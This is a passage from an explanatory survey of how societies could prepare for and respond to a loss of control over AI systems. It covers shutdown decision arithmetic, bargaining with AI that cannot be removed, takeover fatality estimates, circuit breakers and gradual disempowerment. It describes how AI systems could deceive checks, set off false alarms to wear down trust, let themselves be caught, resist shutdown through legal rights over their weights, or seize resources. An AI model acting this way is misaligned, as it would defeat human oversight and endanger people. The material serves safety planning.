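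Stix and colleagues describe how a society could drift into this uncertainty. They expect society eventually to enter a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has everything it needs to cause a loss of control, or could get it without further human help, and only a trigger is missing. They compare this to an assembled bomb that has not been ignited. People could create this state by giving capable systems access to critical infrastructure, either for profit or because competitors are doing the same. A system could also create it by exploiting security flaws to obtain resources that nobody meant it to have.

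The trigger would be a malfunction, which could be misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary fault. Stix and colleagues give the example of some older GPT models that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about the rare string "SolidGoldMagicarp". They call every deployment "a roll of the dice" and consider a loss of control very likely once society has become vulnerable, because solving alignment would not rule out faults like this.

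This conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 40% over 50 years and eventually approaches certainty. But if the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never reach 2%. Stix and colleagues give no estimate of the risk, but they expect economic pressure to push it up. It is an open question whether safeguards could improve fast enough to offset that pressure.

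Unlike a misaligned system, one with an ordinary fault has no reason to hide or resist repair, even if it causes severe damage. Preparation should therefore be more useful against faults than against a system planning a takeover, and the sceptical argument does not apply to faults at all.

A vulnerable society may go a long time without a disaster. Stix and colleagues call this suspended loss of control. The safeguards may be working, or the system may still be gathering resources, and people may be unable to tell which. They advise societies to avoid becoming vulnerable and, if that fails, to keep the loss of control suspended indefinitely. People would then have to reassess the risk whenever a system gained new abilities or permissions.

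A society's vulnerability to an AI system can be easier to observe than the system's intentions. A regulator may not be able to tell whether a system is only pretending to cooperate, but it can check whether the system has access to the power grid and whether staff could run the grid without it. A government could use such checks to decide where to prepare first, without settling whether a treacherous turn is likely. These checks would miss access that a system had gained in secret.

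### What irreversibility does to a decision

The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense. An afternoon spent playing tennis is gone for good. Irreversibility matters to a decision when it removes a choice that might be valuable later, once people know more. The value of keeping such a choice open is called option value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this idea to irreversible environmental decisions in 1974.

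Sunstein gives the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that is currently too expensive to mine. Owning the land gives the investor the option to mine it if costs fall. A shutdown control on a power plant provides a similar option, which is worth paying for even if nobody ever uses it.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that when regulators face an irreversible harm and do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. In an AI incident, responders might do this by isolating the suspect machines while they investigate.

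People who worry about irreversible harm tend to favour "act, then learn" over "wait and learn", but the better choice depends on how much would be lost by waiting. Sunstein cites an estimate from 2000 that delaying cuts in greenhouse gas emissions for ten years would lose very little, although support for waiting was falling by 2008. If an AI system is copying itself, a delay of even one day might matter.

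Acting can also do irreversible harm. A power shutdown that interrupts medical care, for example, may kill people. Sunstein observes in *Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so a rule of avoiding all risk would forbid every option, including doing nothing. Irreversibility therefore cannot settle the matter by itself, and responders have to compare what each choice would permanently rule out.

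Sunstein describes another sense of irreversibility, in which a loss differs in kind from other losses, as when a species dies out. Human extinction or permanent subordination would surely be losses of this sort. We can still assign them numbers to compare decisions, but the numbers leave out part of what would be lost.

### A worked example

Suppose an alarm suggests an AI system has escaped human control. All the numbers here are invented. The alarm has a 2% chance of being true, and an escape that nobody stops would do 1,000 units of harm. A shutdown today would succeed 60% of the time. Responders could instead spend a day checking the alarm and shut down only if it is true, but by then a shutdown would succeed only 20% of the time. For now, assume the check is always right.

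If a shutdown costs 5, the expected benefit compared with doing nothing is

- acting now: 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 − 5 = 7
- waiting: 0.02 × (0.2 × 1,000 − 5) = 3.9

Acting now is better, even though the alarm is almost certainly false. But if a shutdown causes a loss of 10, waiting is better, because it is worth 3.8 and acting now is worth 2.

The result changes because responders who act now shut down after every alarm, whereas those who wait shut down only when the alarm is true. Waiting lowers the chance of stopping a real escape by 40 percentage points, a loss of 8 units whether a shutdown costs 5 or 10. But it also avoids unnecessary shutdowns, which saves an average of 4.9 units per alarm at the lower cost and 9.8 at the higher. Acting now and waiting are equally good when a shutdown costs about 8.2.

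Reducing the harm a shutdown would cause therefore strengthens the case for acting early. If preparation halved that harm from 10 to 5, the best choice would change from waiting to acting now, and its expected benefit would rise from 3.8 to 7. This supports Gruetzemacher's view that food reserves and backup supplies help to contain AI systems as well as to relieve suffering. Such preparations make it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

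The same example can be used to calculate option value. Suppose responders could isolate the suspect machines for a day, so that a shutdown tomorrow would still succeed 60% of the time. Before counting any damage from the isolation itself, this option would be worth 11.9 units if a shutdown did 5 units of damage, and 11.8 if it did 10. The best choice without isolation was worth 7 and 3.8 units respectively, so isolation would be justified if it did no more than 4.9 units of damage in the first case or 8 in the second. The extra day is worth more when a shutdown is more damaging, because it gives responders a chance to avoid a mistaken one.

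The same arithmetic supports caution about the most drastic measures. If a shutdown caused 300 units of harm, acting now would be better than doing nothing only if the alarm were more than 50% likely to be true. This fits Gruetzemacher's demand for extremely high confidence before anyone cuts off electricity on a large scale. Acting on a 2% chance makes sense only if the measure would do little harm compared with the catastrophe.

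### False alarms and deceptive systems

In the example, 49 out of 50 alarms are false. If each shutdown costs 5 units and responders always act immediately, unnecessary shutdowns would cost 245 units for every real escape. Acting immediately is still worthwhile on average, but people might not tolerate it for long. Operators could become slower to obey, or governments could raise the threshold for acting. Stix and colleagues similarly warn that "crying wolf" over minor failures could make people sceptical of the whole danger.

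The decision is also sensitive to how reliable the alarm is, which nobody could know precisely for an event that has never happened. If only 1% of alarms were true, acting now at a cost of 5 would be worth 1 and waiting would be worth 1.95. Responders would need to tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance to choose correctly.

Automatic shutdowns would save time, but they would also act on false alarms. Gruetzemacher considers them generally unsuitable for widespread shutdowns of critical infrastructure. He makes an exception for cases where people can no longer organise containment themselves, for which he suggests automatic triggers with extreme thresholds. Infrastructure operators might also need standing instructions to shut systems down without further orders if nobody can reach them. This would help if an AI system had disabled communications, but an ordinary communications outage could also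 lead to a disastrous shutdown unless the instructions required other signs of an attack.

A deceptive system makes waiting less attractive, because it may pass the check. Suppose that the check misses half of all real escapes but never confirms a false alarm. The value of waiting then falls by half:

| Expected benefit | Shutdown costs 5 | Shutdown costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 7 | 2 |
| Wait, with a perfect check | 3.9 | 3.8 |
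| Wait, with a check that misses half of real escapes | 1.95 | 1.9 |

Acting immediately is now slightly better than waiting, even when the harm from a shutdown is set at 10. After a clean result, there would still be about a 1% chance that the system had escaped, but a shutdown would have only a 20% chance of working and would no longer be worth the harm it causes. The responders would therefore stand down, and they would make this mistake in half of all real escapes.

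But deception does not always favour early action. A system might set off false alarms on purpose until people stopped believing them. And if we assume it can hide perfectly, no test result should reassure us. That would justify treating every capable system as an escaped one, which no society could do while still using such systems. The check is useful only to the extent that it relies on evidence the system cannot control.

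Even a response that seems successful could be misleading. Bostrom describes a system that is willing to be shut down because it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction in a way that makes them think they have learned something important about AI, so that they trust the next system more. If a system were easy to contain, investigators would have to consider whether it had let itself be caught.

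## Game theory of bargaining with AI systems that cannot be removed

If people cannot remove an AI system, or could do so only with losses nobody would accept, they could try to strike a bargain that gives the system a reason to leave them alone. If that failed, their survival would depend on the system's goals and on how much they could endure. Nobody has observed either situation, so the evidence consists of models and guesses. *From Conflict to Coexistence* notes that there is almost no formal modelling of conflict between humans and advanced AI, and names one notable exception, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026).

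### Why both sides attack

The legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein sort AI systems by power. People can reliably control a low-power system, so they do not need to bargain with it. A high-power system could defeat humanity with almost no losses and would gain nothing from a bargain. Their model covers moderate-power systems, which have some chance of winning a conflict but would risk a lot by starting one. It assumes that these systems plan strategically and have goals that conflict with human ones.

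Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, attacking means permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this game, people and the AI system each get a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side also attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the system with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

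These numbers are illustrative and based on the assumptions that the winner takes whatever survives and that striking first is better than being struck. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible. If a one-sided attack were worth only 2,500, for example because it might fail, neither side would want to attack if it trusted the other to keep the peace.

### Trade instead of a peace treaty

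If people promised not to switch the system off, it would have reason to doubt them, since keeping the promise would mean giving up whatever they could gain by breaking it. It would doubt them even more if its power were growing, because people would then do best to attack while they still could. A treaty in which both sides renounced attack would be no more credible, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it.

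Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce that bargain like any other. In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. But exchanges can go on indefinitely, while an attack ends them. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from an attack.

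This calculation treats later gains as worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more exchanges, but this holds only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less to the system than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is better for the system. With these payoffs, the discount must stay below 0.06% per exchange for continued exchange to be better. Larger gains from each exchange would raise this limit, but a system that expected people to replace it or cancel its rights would discount heavily.

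Even when trade is valuable enough, peace is not guaranteed. Each side now prefers to cooperate if the other will, but still prefers to attack if the other will attack. This is called an assurance game, and the outcome depends on trust. Suppose that lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, and that one side believes the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperation is then the better choice if

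10,000p > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above one in six. But if trade is worth only 5,001, p has to be above 99.9%.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence, but only between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the argument more plausible for parties that need each other, but neither involves a party that could manage entirely without the other.

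### What survives a loss of control

Salib and Goldstein designed their proposal for the time before people lose control. They want AI systems to have these rights by the time the first moderate-power system appears, and preferably earlier. People who granted rights to a system they could simply exploit would be giving up an advantage, so the grant would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate. The same offer from people who had already lost control would show only that they had no better option.

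Rights granted early could also make containment harder. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems have inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist, which would make an emergency shutdown hard to justify legally. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict, and that courts' methods for resolving those conflicts could also accommodate an off-switch. Salib and Goldstein expect people to override AI rights after a frightening attack. They may be right, but if AI systems expect this too, the rights give them less reason to cooperate.

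After a loss of control, the first difficulty in bargaining with an AI system is enforcing the agreement. A court could still fine a system that kept its money in a bank, but it could do little to one that controlled the bank or the police. People could also refuse to trade with a system that cheated them. Salib and Goldstein cite the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who argued that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes through reputation and informal norms, with little help from the law. But refusing to trade would hurt the system only if people had something it needed.

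People could sell the resources they own once, and could keep selling their labour for as long as the system had a use for it. They could also offer not to fight. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects 40% from war and should prefer any peaceful share above that. The weaker side can bargain even when its odds are worse. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it would expect 76% and people 4%, and the two could still divide the remaining 20% between them. This surplus would disappear only if the AI could win without any destruction or other loss.

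This is why Salib and Goldstein suggest making AI systems lose more from conquest, for example with an emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips. An imperfect off-switch would serve the same purpose. People would have to build either one before they lost control, and protect it afterwards.

Promises would also be hard to check. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) sets three conditions for cooperation and finds that current AI development meets none of them. Even developers cannot see what an AI system is trying to maximise, and the systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare and no way to deal with people who break their word. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems full privacy and legally require them to report how they use computing power, but a system outside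 human control could refuse.

A system might keep its promises until it was strong enough to do without trade. Salib and Goldstein concede that the bargain would then have delayed the conflict and made it worse for people. They would ban AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but someone would have to enforce that ban too.

Bargaining therefore looks most useful in a stalemate. For example, a system might have spread to more household devices than anyone could clean, but still depend on people to keep them powered and connected. People could not remove the system, but they could make it much harder for it to operate, and both sides would have something to lose. The case for bargaining is much weaker when a system has a decisive strategic advantage.

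### Comparative advantage and the cost of keeping people alive

It may seem that people would have nothing to offer an AI that was better than them at everything. The economic law of comparative advantage shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose an AI system and a town both need research and server repairs, and that the work takes them the following number of hours (all numbers are invented):

| | One unit of research | One repair |
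|---|---|---|
| AI system, in computer time | 1 | 2 |
| Town, in human work | 50 | 4 |

The AI is faster than the town at both repairs and research. But in the time it takes to do one repair, the AI could produce two units of research, whereas the town could produce less than a tenth of a unit in the time it takes to do one. If the town does ten repairs a day in exchange for ten units of research, the AI saves 20 hours of computer time on repairs and spends 10 on the research, so it gains 10 hours a day. The town spends 40 hours on the repairs and gets research that would have taken it 500 hours to produce.

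The example leaves out the land and energy that the town uses. Suppose the AI could seize them and get R extra hours of computer time a day. Let C be the daily cost of the seizure, in the same units, including damage and the risk of failure. The AI would also lose the 10 hours it gains from trade, so seizure pays if

R − C > 10

If C is 5, the AI does better by trading when the town's resources would yield 12 hours, and by taking the resources when they would yield 30.

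Salib and Goldstein accept this. They write that an AI short of energy has a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If it is short of chips instead, it gains little from extra electricity, so R is small and trade can continue. They expect more powerful systems to be less likely to run short of things people need, since they might build fusion reactors. But such a system might also build chip factories, and then the town's electricity would become valuable to it again.

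Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, objects that the law of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour remains available. The law did not guarantee that Europeans would profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land, or that horses would be kept once cars arrived, since a horse's work is not always worth the hay it eats. People could likewise lose their livelihoods without any attack, if the AI paid them less than they needed to live on. Yudkowsky adds that the buyer must have no cheaper way to get the same thing. In the example, the AI might use the town's electricity to run repair robots and still have power to spare.

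The objection shows that trade alone cannot guarantee safety, but not that seizure would always benefit the AI. Whether it would depends on what the AI lacks, what it would lose in a conquest and how easily it could replace human labour. No one can yet measure these for such a system.

### Whether people would survive under AI control

Even if bargaining failed, the AI might spare people because it cared about them slightly. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), the AI safety researcher Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would kill about 50% of people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. His estimate excludes cases where the systems gain power through trade and largely keep their side of the deals.

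Greenblatt considers three causes of death. The first is industrial expansion. AI systems that held all the power and had no reason to spare people would kill everyone as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans or dismantling the planet for materials. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for sparing people might therefore be enough to prevent these deaths.

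He thinks it about 85% likely that the systems would have such a wish. The wish might be left over from training, or the systems might expect a reward from someone else who cared about humans, such as aliens they met later. He gives about a 20% chance that a slight wish would not be enough, for example because the systems were impatient or were racing one another. After some adjustments, he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion.

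The second cause is the takeover itself, in which AI systems might kill people to win or to stop them from fighting back later. Greenblatt guesses that this would kill about a quarter of people on average if industrial expansion did not cause extinction, and that a slight wish to spare them would do little to prevent it. He expects weaker systems to kill a larger share, because they would find it harder to win without doing so. Defences that made a takeover less likely could therefore make a successful one deadlier. The third cause, an active wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition, adds about a 4% chance of extinction.

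Yudkowsky agrees that sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources, but he does not think this helps. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He compares asking an AI to leave it that light to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion. Arnault could afford it, but he would need a reason to pay. Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the energy stored in living things could give an AI a useful head start on its other projects.

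The main disagreement is about whether an AI that seized power would care about people. Greenblatt puts the chance at 85%, but a commenter on his notes puts it at no more than 10 to 15%. The commenter argues that getting an AI to care about humans in the right way would take very successful alignment work, which would probably have prevented the takeover. Using the commenter's figure in Greenblatt's reasoning raises the chance of extinction from about 25% to at least about 85%, unless the systems did not want to expand quickly.

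These percentages are their authors' beliefs and are not based on data. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and very speculative, and says that moderate disagreements about the numbers should not change what people do. Any survivors would still have lost power over their future.

### What refuges could add

Refuges are shelters stocked and staffed so that a small group can survive a global catastrophe and help rebuild afterwards. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, analyse how they could do this across a range of disasters. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, is more doubtful. A refuge is worth building only if its occupants survive and can then help civilisation recover in a way that other survivors could not. Beckstead thinks the occupants would not survive a runaway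 AI, because such a powerful adversary could probably destroy any survivors.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that even if an AI did not bother to hunt down people who posed no threat, they would still face the side effects of unlimited industrial growth. It reports that forecasters often suggest an AI might leave remote populations alone, and that these populations might live through a nuclear or biological attack. People could not wait out the industrial growth in shelters. Swiss bunkers have room for the country's whole population, but food for only four and a half months.

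Refuges make more sense if the AI eventually loses. A failed takeover could involve an engineered pandemic, and an emergency shutdown of electricity could lead to famine. Beckstead finds refuges most promising in food crises and social collapse, though even then they would add little to the world's stock of food or skills. Their advantage would be that they are isolated and keep people, supplies and skills together in one organised group. Beckstead suspects that money would do more good if spent on general reserves of food, skills and equipment, or on testing ways to expand food production quickly in a crisis.

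## Losing control without an adversary: fast failures and slow dependence

Bargaining and deterrence only work on an AI system that has goals of its own. People could also lose control of systems that have no such goals, either because automated agents react to one another too fast for anyone to step in, or because people hand over so much work that they can no longer take it back. Other industries have well-tested remedies for fast failures, but there are hardly any for slow dependence.

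### How a circuit breaker works

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental losses of control. An automatic trigger halts the process, people inspect it, and then they reset it. The best-documented example is in US stock markets.

If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A computer checks the index every second. During a halt, traders can reconsider their orders. Trading in each share then resumes with an auction that matches waiting buyers and sellers.

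The exchanges arrived at these figures by trial and error, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They introduced the first halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. The thresholds were fixed numbers of points, so they became smaller in percentage terms as share prices rose. In October 1997 a fall of only 4.54% stopped trading, though the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. When trading resumed, prices dropped further and a second halt closed the market for the day. The low thresholds may have added to the selling. The exchanges then raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%, which turned out to be too high.

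During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. The rules then in force would not have halted trading so late in the day even for a 10% fall. But the Chicago futures exchange's own circuit breaker stopped trading in the main share-index future for five seconds. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased and the price began to recover, even though the program that had been selling heavily kept running for several more minutes.

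The pause did not protect the markets linked to that futures contract. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell paused their own systems, and the trouble moved to individual shares, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*. Some shares traded for a penny. Regulators responded by requiring a five-minute halt in any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In 2012 the exchanges lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts to their present levels.

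The new thresholds stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. More than 9,000 shares halted on time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of exchanges and trading firms assessing their own rules, concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but it could not observe what would have happened without them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which used a comparison group, found that prices swung more widely just after reopening but that the halts helped stabilise the market overall.

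Traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell and so bring it about. Some evidence from China supports this "magnet effect", but the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that US traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020. A circuit breaker gives people time to think, which is enough only if speed was the problem. The March 2020 halts did not remove the cause of the selling, and on all four days the market fell further after it reopened.

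Nuclear reactors have a similar mechanism, the emergency shutdown or scram. When sensors detect a dangerous condition, control rods enter the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. But the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of what it produced at full power, so a stopped reactor still needs cooling. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

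### Circuit breakers for AI agents

The method can work for interacting AI agents only if people can measure when something is going wrong. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests watching for a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents monopolising a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The breaker might first raise the cost of transactions or limit their rate, and pause all non-essential agents only if that failed. Full operation would resume once people had identified the type of anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

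The thresholds would be hard to set. Exchanges know from their records how unusual a 7% fall is. The S&P 500 has fallen that far below the previous close on only 16 days since 1962. Nobody has records like that for AI agents, and a burst of transactions might only mean that a new service had become popular. Even with decades of data, exchanges set thresholds that proved too low in 1997 and too high in 2010, but they could correct them because no single mistake was ruinous.

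Watching each agent separately would not be enough, because agents that behave alike could crash the market together while each stayed within its own limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that institutions using the same models and data may behave alike. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how closely agents' actions are correlated and requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade. The delay always applies, so it needs no threshold, but it gives up some of the speed that people use the agents for.

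The system must also have a safe state to stop in. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but it doesn't define the term, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*. A stock exchange can close for 15 minutes without much harm. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the equipment down in a set order. Gruetzemacher wants breakers that disconnect the system if the breakers themselves fail, and a restricted "safe mode" for restarting it. Disconnection is a sensible default for an agent that trades shares but could kill someone if the agent runs a ventilator, so designers would have to work out the safe state for each use.

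False alarms must cause little enough disruption that people will tolerate them. The stepwise response helps, since a brief slowdown disrupts little and a breaker can impose it on weak evidence. The disruption from a full pause depends partly on how well people have practised restarting. US exchanges rehearse market-wide halts four times a year. While preparing for one such test in 2019, they found they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a full-day halt.

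Agents that belong to many companies are also harder to stop, because no single organisation can reach them all. Even in US markets, the futures exchange stopped trading manually in March 2020. It did so about a minute after each halt began, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. The law does little to solve this problem. Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained when operation could resume. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 he analysed, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible for physical and agentic systems, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means rather than legal authority. A database of harms leaves out cases where a quick stop prevented any harm, so the true record is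 probably better.

### How people could lose influence gradually

A circuit breaker trips when something crosses a threshold, and slow dependence on AI may never produce such a moment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system sought power and each one did what it was asked. They reason that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these systems depend on people to function.

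Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people need.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the army might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. They argue that such states can act more independently of their citizens' wishes, and that a state funded by AI companies and defended by AI systems could be much more independent still.

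Culture also depends on people, since a belief that destroys the community holding it usually disappears with that community. This limit on destructive beliefs would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on among themselves.

People could still vote and boycott companies, but doing so would have less effect. In the milder version of this future, people are rich but decide little. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford to live.

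Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy government may not correct an unhealthy economy, because influence between the two can do harm as easily as good. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both public policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also weaken another. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Competition also pushes both companies and governments to replace people with AI. A company that keeps human managers may lose to a faster rival, and a government that keeps human analysts may fear falling behind other countries.

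This is also why they call the loss "effectively irreversible". People correct their institutions by voting, striking, refusing to cooperate and, as a last resort, rebelling. Strikes achieve little when employers do not need the workers, and AI surveillance could prevent protests from forming. Many people might not see a problem while the economy was growing.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that influence could decline, but a weaker one that people could never restore it, because no society has ever done without human labour, so there is no precedent. They think people can still intervene now.

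With slow dependence, it is hard to know when to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice their control declining until they have already given up their authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents directly, so early adopters of AI may well feel more powerful. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. These measures could trigger a response if anyone knew which values were dangerous, but Kulveit and colleagues list that as an open research question.

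### What could reverse it

The most direct remedy is to give decisions back to people. For instance, a law could require a human official to make every decision to refuse a welfare benefit. But the more such a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries without the rule would gain an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

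A right to decide is also of little use to someone who can no longer judge the case. Perez reports that the legal scholar Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that they rely on checks people cannot perform. People monitoring a process lose attention when they rarely have to intervene.

Skills fade as well. In a 2014 study, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and steer by hand was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

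A more recent example comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

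These were all trained professionals, who could presumably recover with practice. Reversal would be much harder once nobody had learned the skill. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will take over, even before it can do them. If a tenth of an organisation's experienced staff left each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would remain after seven years and about an eighth after twenty.

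Practised staff can restore a service by hand after losing control of the systems that run it, as they did on the Ukrainian power grid. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies and switched off substations remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that operators needed to switch the substations back on from the control room. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. More than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working and staff were operating some substations manually.

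The attackers were human, but the companies' problem would have been much the same if an AI system had locked them out or had simply stopped working. They recovered because the breakers could be worked by hand, the crews knew how, and the grid was largely undamaged. But many control systems in the US have no manual backup, as the journalist Kim Zetter noted when she reconstructed the attack for *Wired* in 2016. Keeping one means paying for equipment and drills that seem wasteful in most years, and competition pushes companies to cut such costs.

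Running a few dozen substations by hand is also a much smaller task than taking back control of an economy. In a blackout, everyone knows that something is wrong and agrees on what state to return to. After decades of gradual dependence, people might not agree that anything is wrong or on what state to return to.

The state could also break up AI-run organisations, which goes further than the antitrust-style removal of individual AI decision-makers. Splitting one AI-run company into five would reduce its political influence, but it would not put people back in charge of any of the five. Stronger competition might even speed up automation. A break-up would help more if some of the parts went to human managers able to run them, or if it stopped one supplier's AI from running many institutions at once.

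### Objections to the gradual account

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would notice what was happening, organise and fight back. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

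Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this. They argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, and that AI companies will use their growing wealth to win over governments and the public. But resistance would be strongest early on, while employers still need workers and states still need taxpayers. The outcome depends on whether resistance grows before people lose their leverage, and neither side estimates how fast either would happen. Jedlička does not promise a better outcome either, since he thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict.

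Another objection is that people would own the AI systems and could tell them to protect human interests. Kulveit and colleagues reply that every system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. They also cite an argument that ownership does not guarantee power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were human too, so this example shows that present owners could lose their power, not that humanity would.

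The comparison with oil states is also open to question. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were well established before it found oil in the late 1960s. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that needs its citizens for none of these roles.

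## Engineering studies of shutting down networks and electronics

An AI system is easiest to contain while it is still in one building. The hardest case is a rogue AI that has already copied itself around the world, where "rogue" means acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do about such a system on its own and at short notice. Vermeer finds no option likely to work reliably.

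### What the study asked

Keating reports in *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, noticed people proposing "wild options" for stopping an AI as if they were viable. Vermeer's paper examines three of these options. The United States could try to shut down the global internet, detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground, or release AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or delete it. Such AI tools are still speculative.

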